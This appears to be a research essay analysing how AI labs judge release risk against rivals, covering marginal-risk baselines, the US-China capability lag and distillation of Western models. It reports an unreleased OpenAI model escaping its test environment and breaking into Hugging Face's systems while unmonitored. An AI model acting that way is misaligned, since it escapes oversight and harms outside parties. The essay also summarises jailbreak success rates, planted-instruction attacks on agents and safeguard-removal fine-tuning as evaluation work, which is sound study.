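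This is true only if the Western model is no better at hacking than the Chinese one. If it is better, then even people who would have switched get more dangerous help. Write D(m) for the amount of dangerous help that model m can give once someone has removed its safeguards, and U for the most that people can already get from models without effective safeguards. A lab can argue that safeguards on m make little difference only if

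D(m) ≤ U.

This looks like the matching rule, but fewer models count towards U. When OpenAI released o1, it raised the capability frontier that other labs could match. It did not raise U if its safeguards worked, because nobody outside OpenAI had the weights. Anyone could download R1's weights, so R1 could raise U even though it did not raise the capability frontier. Chinese labs matter more for safeguards than for capability largely because they release the weights of so many of their strongest models.

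OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight reasoning models, in August 2025. Because anyone could retrain the published weights, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

They trained the model to stop refusing, and then to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on problems related to creating biological threats, and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" exercises, in which a player breaks into a computer system to find hidden text. They then compared the model with o3, OpenAI's leading closed reasoning model at the time, and with open-weight models, including an updated R1 from DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and a Qwen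 3 reasoning model from Alibaba.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High for both biology and hacking. Compared with existing open-weight models, it might have slightly increased the biological help available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. On most of the biology tests, existing open models scored close to the specially trained gpt-oss without such training. The comparison is fairly cautious, because an attacker could also have retrained the Chinese models.

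Chinese labs clearly counted in this assessment. Without them, U would have depended on much weaker Western open-weight models, and gpt-oss would have looked like a larger step. The Chinese models provided extra reassurance, but OpenAI did not need them to justify the release under its own framework. The comparison with o3 had already put gpt-oss below High, so OpenAI did not have to use the adjustment clause.

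If gpt-oss had reached High, the comparison with Chinese models could have been decisive. OpenAI might have argued that its release would add little because similar Chinese models were already available. Outside testing would have been much more important in that case, because OpenAI would have run the tests, chosen the comparison models and decided whether to release.

### When the baseline keeps rising

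U almost never falls, because published weights stay available. A developer that judges each release by its marginal risk therefore takes as its baseline whatever the least careful developer has already made available. After OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the next developer could include it in that baseline.

Suppose every developer considers a release acceptable if it raises the yearly chance of a serious biological attack by no more than 5% of its current level. Eight such releases, one after another, would raise the chance by

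1.05⁸ − 1 ≈ 48%.

Each developer could truthfully report that its own contribution was small.

A defender of marginal risk can reply that if a Chinese lab was about to publish an equally capable model, a Western lab that held back would have delayed the increase in danger by a few weeks at most. This is a good reply when the Western model is no more dangerous than what is already available. It is weaker when the Western model is slightly more dangerous, because the Western lab then raises the baseline itself and gives the next Chinese lab the same excuse.

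OpenAI's framework partly solves this problem. To decide whether a model is High for biology, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots could help with such work. A Chinese release in 2026 can't change that baseline, so it can't make an American model appear less capable. OpenAI uses a moving baseline only afterwards, when it decides how much protection to require.

To address this problem, Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its share of the total risk is small. This should make a series of small increases harder to miss, but it would not stop them, and readers of Anthropic's reports would still need to know how fast the total was growing. Both companies could go further by setting a limit on the total increase since a fixed date. Past that limit, they would no longer accept a small marginal risk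 as a reason to proceed.

### Whether nationality predicts carefulness

Using Chinese labs as the baseline for weak safeguards makes sense only if their safeguards are weak. The most striking evidence comes from a September 2025 report by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. The most secure DeepSeek model it tested was R1-0528, an update of R1. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

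CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American AI to succeed abroad. A lab can also train its models to resist a well-known jailbreak without making them much safer against new ones. Still, a gap of 86 percentage points is too large to blame on the choice of test. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek also rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as an early version of GPT-4o. They found R1 considerably safer with the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own service, but people who download the weights don't get those filters.

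For stopping determined attackers, whether a model's weights are public matters more than where its developer is based. An American open-weight model may resist a clever prompt better than R1 does, but refusals in either model offer little protection against someone who can retrain it.

In broader assessments, American as well as Chinese companies receive low grades. The Future of Life Institute publishes an index that grades AI companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and disclosure. In the December 2025 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received grades in the C range. Two other American companies, xAI and Meta, received Ds, as did the Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek. Alibaba, also Chinese, received a D minus. In the summer 2026 index, the companies that failed included xAI, DeepSeek and the French lab Mistral.

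There were no Chinese labs at the top of the December table, but nationality was very little help in predicting which labs were at the bottom. Public promises have also been an unreliable guide. xAI, Mistral and Zhipu all signed the safety commitments that governments and companies agreed in Seoul in 2024. DeepSeek did not, yet it received the same failing grade as two of the signatories.

The grades probably understate how careful Chinese labs are. When Zhipu and DeepSeek failed the July 2025 index, the Institute cautioned that it was grading companies partly on voluntary self-governance and information sharing, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture. China also regulates AI by law, so its companies have less reason to write their own policies. But many of China's rules concern political content and the labelling of AI output, and a model that satisfies them could still help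 someone break into a hospital's computers. And a competitor that needs strong evidence of a lab's safeguards can't get it if the lab doesn't disclose them, whatever the reason.

A good written policy doesn't guarantee careful practice either. OpenAI had some of the most detailed safety rules in the industry, but in July 2026 one of its unreleased models escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI disclosed the incident, which a more secretive lab might not have done, so comparing labs by their known accidents would be unfair to those that report them.

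This evidence supports judging developers one at a time. If xAI were close to a highly capable model and its safeguards were as poor as its grade suggests, it would release Anthropic from its commitments to delay, just as DeepSeek would. Leaving Chinese labs out of Appendix A would therefore matter only if every American and European lab near the threshold were careful and a Chinese lab were not. Anthropic would then have to decide whether a careless lab behind it was a good enough reason to stop waiting, and the answer would depend largely on how many months behind that lab was.

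## How far behind Chinese models are, and what that does to the rule

Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. Estimates from 2026 range from under two months to nine months, and some analysts put the gap at 3% or less. Under the matching rule, counting Chinese labs as rivals raises a Western lab's ceiling only when a Chinese model is the best available. The rule's effect also depends on how long Chinese labs would take to catch up if Western labs stopped.

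### Estimates in months

Epoch AI calculated the seven-month figure using its Capabilities Index (ECI). It gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best fit all the known results, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

For each day, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best American model was no better than the best Chinese model released by that day, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap was never less than 4 months. It peaked at 14 months because no Chinese model overtook GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024. Every model that set the overall record was American.

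That comparison stopped in December 2025. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same comparison, since almost all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. The open models were 4 months and 8 points behind on average.

Those two numbers seem inconsistent. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so an 8-point gap should mean a lag of nearly seven months. But Epoch AI used a lenient standard to measure the lag. It reran the calculation many times on resampled test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

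CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind. CAISI treats a model like a student taking an exam. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI reports abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds were 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times as good, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks at which V4 Pro had an even chance. The American model closest to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was eight months older.

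CAISI is not neutral, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have dropped the ones V4 Pro did well on.

### Why percentages make the gap look smaller

Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best U.S. and Chinese models at only 2.7% in March 2026. The figure compares their scores on Chatbot Arena, which come from users' votes (Fortune, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model is Dola-Seed-2.0, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

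A gap of 2.7% is about 40 points. Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the chance that a voter prefers the American model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) ≈ 56%.

The percentage means very little because the zero on such a scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1.6% without any change in how people vote.

On Arena, where people vote between models, the American lead grew slightly in the year after R1, to 2.7%. In February 2025, R1 was 0.4% behind o1, which means voters preferred o1 about 51% of the time. The Next Web (2026) said the gap had collapsed to 2.7% from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, but those older figures come from benchmarks rather than votes, so the comparison can't show how much the gap shrank.

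Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, also reports the gap as a percentage. Its figure averaged 10% to 15% over the year before June 2026, then fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The figure fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

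Percentage gaps shrink when a test is too easy for both models. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%. An average over many easy tests will make the models look nearly equal, however far apart they are on difficult work.

Converting a percentage gap into a delay also requires knowing how fast scores are rising. A 3% gap might take a month to close or a year. A lab that wants to know when a Chinese release will count as permission needs an estimate in months.

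### Public tests and unreleased models

Developers can also train their models to score highly on well-known tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. But in its technical paper, as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek put V4 roughly 3 to 6 months behind the frontier.

CAISI's longer estimate depends partly on tests whose questions are not public. V4 Pro was close to Opus 4.6 on two public benchmarks, scoring 74% compared with 79% on SWE-bench Verified and 90% compared with 91% on GPQA Diamond. It was further behind on a set of abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen, with 46% compared with 63%, and on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, with 44% compared with 60%. Tuning V4 to public tests would produce this pattern, but the private tests may also be harder. Epoch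 AI sees a similar pattern among open-weight models generally and thinks their developers probably tune more aggressively.

The lag also varies by subject. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matches the overall ability of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking it matches Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai (Zhipu) placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

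None of these estimates fully covers models that American labs withhold from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. Such models matter when comparing the two countries' strength, but not when applying the matching rule, which covers only public releases.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the lag seem almost gone. Moonshot announced the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights within two weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that people see). Kimi K3 also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's general ranking and cost 40% less.

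In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) found that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consisted of agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 is strong, and the index did not account for the difficulty of each test. The ECI estimates difficulty from the results, so it is a better guide to overall ability.

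Epoch AI had published only a few results for Kimi K3 at that point, so scaling01 calculated a provisional score of 155.5. Epoch AI later gave it 157.3. The later score falls between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2), from early February, and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), from early March, so the estimate in months stays the same.

Moonshot's own results were more favorable to Kimi K3. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12. But two thirds of the benchmarks tested agentic tasks or image understanding, and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

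The lag is shortest on the day a Chinese model sets a new record, and it grows until another Chinese model beats that record. By 1 September no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had beaten Kimi K3, and almost six months had gone by since American models passed its score.

### Estimates from autumn 2026

Bloomberg Intelligence published its 3% figure in early October. By early December, no Chinese model ranked in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag might reach nine months, and linked it to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

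The gap on the Artificial Analysis index was only 4 points in January, but some of the increase since then probably comes from a change in the test. In the new version, non-public questions make up 60% of the score and complex agent tasks 55% (a question can be both). The more recent increase, from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, is harder to attribute to the test. The best American score rose by 7 points in that time and the best Chinese score by 1. Huxiu attributes this to a rapid series of American releases.

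Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate came before most of that widening, so both figures could have been right when they appeared. The lag had probably grown by December, at least on difficult agentic tasks. But one autumn of releases is weak evidence of a lasting trend, since Kimi K3 had seemed to show the opposite in July.

Some Chinese models had lost their price advantage too. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the index at about $1 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at about $5. A lab that had promised not to undercut its rivals could have cited R1 to justify a price cut in January 2025, but GLM-5.4's higher cost per task would not have justified one.

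### What the lag does to a lab's ceiling

If the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year, a seven-month lag is worth

14 × 7/12 ≈ 8 points.

Epoch AI compares a gap of this size to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A four-month lag corresponds to about 5 points, and a 14-month lag to about 16.

Suppose OpenAI had adopted the matching rule and checked its ceiling on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 held the record at 162.5. The table gives the ceiling for three choices of rivals, first with a seven-month lag and then with the scores that Epoch AI had recorded by that date:

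| Developers that OpenAI may match | Ceiling with a 7-month lag | Ceiling from actual scores |
|---|---|---|
| Other leading American labs | 162.5 | 162.5 |
| Other leading American labs and Chinese labs | 162.5 | 162.5 |
| Chinese labs only | 154.3 | 157.3 |

Adding Chinese labs to the American ones changes nothing here, but a rule that let OpenAI match only Chinese releases would be much stricter. OpenAI would have had to hold back GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from March, until a Chinese lab released something at least as good. This is an odd result for anyone who thinks that only competition with China justifies a release, since a lab that followed the idea literally would always have to wait for a Chinese lab to release first.

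The American lead depended on two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The best score from any other American company in Epoch AI's data was 157.1, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. If a lab had counted only Google, Meta and xAI as rivals, adding Moonshot would have raised its ceiling by 0.2 points. That difference is far too small to matter, because Epoch AI's 90% range for Moonshot's Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. But it means Chinese labs would have started to affect the ceiling as soon as Anthropic and OpenAI stopped releasing better models.

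### If every Western lab stood still

The choice of rivals matters most if all the Western labs hold back together. Let F be the frontier score on the day they stop releasing stronger models, L the Chinese lag in months, and r the rate at which Chinese labs improve, in points per month. After t months the best Chinese model scores

C(China) = F + r × (t − L).

Chinese labs catch up after L months, and from then on only they advance the frontier. A Western lab that counts them as rivals is allowed to match their advances, while one that counts only other Western labs has to stay at F because none of those labs is advancing.

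With r at 14 points a year, the results are:

| Chinese lag when Western labs stop | Starting gap | Chinese labs draw level after | Ceiling after two years if they count | Ceiling after two years if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 points | 4 months | F + 23 | F |
| 7 months | 8 points | 7 months | F + 20 | F |
| 14 months | 16 points | 14 months | F + 12 | F |

With no pause at all, the frontier would have risen by 28 points in the same two years.

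The table assumes that every Western lab stops on the same day and none cheats, while no Chinese lab joins in. It also assumes that Chinese labs keep up their pace without new Western models to learn from, which is doubtful. Finally, it assumes that Western labs keep training in private, so they can match a Chinese release as soon as it appears.

On these assumptions, the pause delays the frontier once, by the length of the lag, whether or not Western labs count Chinese labs as rivals. That choice does affect where the Western labs end up. With a seven-month lag, Western labs that refused to follow Chinese ones would be 20 points behind after two years, which is the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

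That is a strong argument for counting Chinese labs in this case only if Chinese progress doesn't depend on new Western releases. If it does, refusing to follow would slow the whole frontier.

How fast Chinese models improve matters as much as how far behind they are. The time they take to catch up is the starting gap divided by their pace, r, so an 8-point gap takes seven months to close at 14 points a year, 14 months at half that pace, and over two years at a quarter of it.

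For this reason scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is the time since American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking gap, which is what a pause would gain, is the time until Chinese models are as good as the best American model is now. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview would score 161 on the ECI. Chinese models as a group were projected to reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. Moonshot or Z.ai would reach it in just under nine months if it kept to its own faster trend.

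So a pause in April 2026 might have gained roughly twice as much time as Kimi K3's lag of four or five months suggests. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because Epoch AI later scored Kimi K3 almost 2 points higher than scaling01 had assumed.

### A Chinese lead on one kind of task

Kimi K3 trailed overall but led in front-end coding. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) argues that there may never be one Chinese company that beats the Americans at everything, but that different companies may pull ahead in different areas. His example is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whose Seedance is among the most capable video generators.

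If a lab applies the matching rule task by task, a Chinese lead on one task raises the limit for that task only, and the lab's new model has to stay within the limit on every task. Suppose a Western lab has a model that builds better websites than Fable 5 but worse ones than Moonshot's Kimi K3, and is no better than its Western rivals at anything else. The lab may release this model only if Moonshot counts as a rival. If the model also sets a record in mathematics, the lab can't release it whether or not Moonshot counts.

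General-purpose models tend to improve at many things together, so a Chinese lead in one capability will seldom be enough to let a Western lab release such a model. It could easily be enough for a specialised product. If Seedance were the best video generator, a Western lab that counted ByteDance as a rival could release a video generator just as good, and no limit on other capabilities would prevent the release.

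How much a lead matters also depends on the task. A model that is better at building websites poses little danger. But Kimi K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing GPU kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. That skill makes research experiments faster and cheaper, so under the rule, a Chinese lead there would allow Western labs to release models that speed up AI development itself.

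Kimi K3 was far behind the leading models at hacking. The British government's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers asked it to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5.

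Counting Moonshot would therefore not have raised a lab's ceiling for hacking. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had no defenders, so this is far from proof that it could break into a well-protected company. The result is still a good reason for Western labs to consider Kimi K3 when they decide on safeguards.

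## Whether a capability copied from Western models counts as a rival's

Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at front-end coding, but Anthropic may have unwillingly helped to build it. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accuses Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Fable 5's output. If the accusation is true, a rule that lets Anthropic match its rivals, and counts Moonshot as one, would let Anthropic justify a new release by pointing to a model trained on the output of its own.

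### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". A lab that pays to use the teacher gets only its answers, not its parameters. The lab sends it a large number of questions, throws out the bad answers, and trains the student to predict the good ones. For a question x and an answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …],

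where p is the probability that the student gives each token. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

This teaches the student much more per answer than the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero, which gives each answer a single score. R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a set of 2024 competition problems. A student that copies one of those solutions gets a correction at every token, and it can learn from problems it would never have solved by trial and error.

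DeepSeek tested the difference on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It trained one version with over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and another on 800,000 examples generated with R1. These are the scores in *DeepSeek-R1*, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Qwen with reinforcement learning | Qwen distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
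| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model easily beat the one trained without a teacher, but it didn't match its own teacher, R1, on any of these tests. R1 is about 20 times as large, so a bigger student might have come closer.

The answers are also cheap. If each of the 800,000 examples were 5,000 tokens long, they would cost about $8,800 at R1's launch price and $240,000 at o1's. The lab would still have to pay to train the student, but a leading American model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time.

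Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder to copy, but there are ways around this. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to them. It also had Claude grade answers, to use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Other labs may ask a teacher model to write tens of thousands of practice tasks. A student model that practises on such tasks does more than imitate, and could end up better than its teacher.

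### The allegations against DeepSeek

OpenAI complained within days of R1's release. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that companies in China and elsewhere were "constantly trying to distill" leading American models. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether DeepSeek had done this to build R1, which would have broken OpenAI's terms of service.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The R1 paper says DeepSeek trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately include such answers in the last phase of that training. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency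 Report* quotes the company as saying that it licenses data from outside suppliers.

DeepSeek did not publish the data with its paper, so outsiders can't check this directly. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover* calls the disclosure opaque. But DeepSeek did run a useful control experiment. It applied reinforcement learning to a small Qwen mathematics model from August 2024, which can't have learned to reason from o1's answers because o1-preview came out a month later. The model's AIME score rose to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version.

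Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, couldn't be certain that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's outputs, but he thought other labs' attempts to replicate R1 showed that DeepSeek probably hadn't needed them. Reinforcement learning works only if the base model already makes decent guesses, and Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* raises the possibility that V3 did so partly because it had been trained on other models' answers found online.

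DeepSeek probably didn't need to copy o1's reasoning to make R1, though nobody outside the company can rule out that it did so. Some American accounts go beyond this evidence. In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee as fact that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack.

### The allegations of 2026

The accusations became more detailed in February 2026. OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to a memo described by the Taipei Times (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs used resellers.

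| Lab | Exchanges | Abilities it was after | How Anthropic traced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | Account data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers, vision | Account data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Account data, and timing that fitted its product plans |

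Anthropic competes with these labs and uses distillation to argue for export controls, and its post describes the evidence without reproducing it. But the details are specific, and other companies told Anthropic that they had seen some of the same users on their own services. DeepSeek accounts for about 1% of the exchanges, which is less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models. This is weak evidence that DeepSeek's models depend on Claude. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are much stronger evidence that its models do.

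In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made similar accusations in a memo. He said distillation produces models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports.

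The security agencies' advisory followed on 8 September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation the "critical core" of their work rather than a supplement. It also calls DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data taken from American models.

The section on DeepSeek lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3, but most of them didn't exist when R1 came out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out five weeks later, and GPT-5 more than six months later. DeepSeek may have used the later models for updated versions of its own, but they can't have contributed to the original R1, so most of the list is irrelevant to the events of January 2025.

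China's position became clearer in November, when Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carried the story, reports that American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but promised nothing concrete.

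A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 of o1's answers to improve a Qwen model, but warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

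### Can a lab license itself?

If a Western lab releases a model, a Chinese lab distils it, and the Western lab then cites the copy as a rival's release, the Western lab seems to have given itself permission to match it. This cycle could repeat quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

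Under the strict matching rule, a pure copy can't do this. If the Western lab obeyed the rule, a rival had already released something at least as good as its model, so

score of copy ≤ score of source ≤ C(R),

and the ceiling stays where it was. A copy matters only if the lab had already broken the rule. Suppose its rivals had reached 95 when it released a model scoring 100, and the copy scores 98. The ceiling rises to 98, so the lab can release more models up to that level. It still has no permission to go past 100.

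The looser promise, not to advance the frontier meaningfully, is easier to abuse. Suppose a lab may go *a* points beyond its best rival, and each copy falls *k* points short of its source. Every round of copying then raises the lab's limit by *a* − *k*. If *a* is 2 and *k* is 1, the lab can gain one point per round even if no rival does more than copy it. If *k* is more than 2, the limit stops rising. Chinese models have usually trailed by about 8 points on Epoch AI's index, so copying normally wouldn't raise the limit on overall capability, though it might on one narrow skill.

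A model that copies several teachers can raise a lab's ceiling even under the strict rule. Suppose one American model scores 100 at coding and 80 at mathematics, and another scores 80 and 100, so both average 90. A student that learns each subject from the better teacher and scores 95 at both averages 95. It would raise both American labs' ceilings if they compared average scores, but not if they applied the rule to each subject separately. This could easily happen, because Moonshot allegedly used models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

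A Chinese lab can also improve a copy through its own research. If the source scores 100, the copy scores 96, and further training adds 8 points, the result scores 104 and raises the ceiling for everyone, including the source's maker. Kimi K3 would be an example if Moonshot did use Fable 5, since it can't have learned to beat Fable 5 at front-end coding by imitation alone.

Whether that should count depends on the purpose of the rule. A lab that matches the frontier to keep its customers can count the improved copy at 104, because customers can buy it wherever it came from. A lab that wants to avoid speeding up its competitors has a reason not to count it, because if the Chinese lab would have reached only 97 without copying, the Western lab's release led to the advance it now wants to match. Such a lab could promise not to cite any model it believes was trained on its own outputs. A company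 that has publicly accused Moonshot of copying Claude should find it awkward to cite Moonshot's next model as independent progress.

DeepSeek describes R1 as an independent discovery that used a little distilled text, and there is no good reason to discount it for that. Most language models are trained on web data that includes plenty of AI-written text, so a rule that excluded every model trained on any such text would also exclude most Western labs' models.

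### Who else can use the copy

A copy of one Western lab's model gives another Western lab new permission only if the second lab doesn't already count the original as a rival's. Suppose labs A and B both sell closed models that score 100, and a Chinese lab publishes the weights of a copy of A's model. Lab C doesn't count A or B as rivals, and the best model from its rivals scores 88. The best Western open-weight model scores 85.

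| Planned release | Ceiling before | After a copy scoring 93 | After an improved copy scoring 104 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model from A or B | 100 | 100 | 104 |
| Closed model from C | 88 | 93 | 104 |
| Open-weight model from any of them, matching only open weights | 85 | 93 | 104 |

In the bottom row, a pure copy completes the loop. Lab A has never published its weights, but it can now cite a copy of its own closed model as a precedent for publishing some. A promise about price has the same weakness, because a copy can be sold cheaply when someone else paid for the research.

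Something close to this may have happened with gpt-oss. To assess the danger of releasing it, OpenAI compared it with open models including Kimi K2 and an updated version of DeepSeek's R1. According to an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o, and DeepSeek also distilled OpenAI's models. If so, some of the existing risk that made gpt-oss seem to add little came from OpenAI. The same advisory lists the smaller gpt-oss model among those that Moonshot later used. The comparison didn't decide the matter, because OpenAI had other grounds for the release.

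### What dependence would mean for a pause

In his Senate testimony, Chhabra said distillation helps Chinese labs "compensate for their deficit in compute." Anthropic's *2028* paper cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese labs use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data. The more Chinese labs depend on distillation, the weaker the claim that they would simply carry on if Western labs held back.

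A rough model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose Western models improve by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and Chinese models stay 8 points behind. Chinese labs gain x points a year from their own work and the rest from copying. Copying brings in less as the gap shrinks, because there is less left to learn, so it adds k points a year for each point of the gap, where k = (14 − x)/8. If Western labs stop releasing better models, Chinese labs draw level after

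t = (1/k) × ln(1 + 8k/x) years,

and then advance by only x points a year. F is the frontier when Western labs stop:

| Share of Chinese progress that comes from copying | Chinese labs draw level after | Best Chinese model after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | F + 20 |
| Half | 10 months | F + 8 |
| Six sevenths | 16 months | F + 1 |

Even if Chinese labs depended heavily on copying, a pause wouldn't stop them immediately, because they could keep learning from models Western labs had already released. It would slow them more once they had caught up and had nothing better to copy. Two years into a pause, the frontier would be 20 points higher if Chinese labs didn't depend on copying, but only about one point higher if they depended on it for most of their progress.

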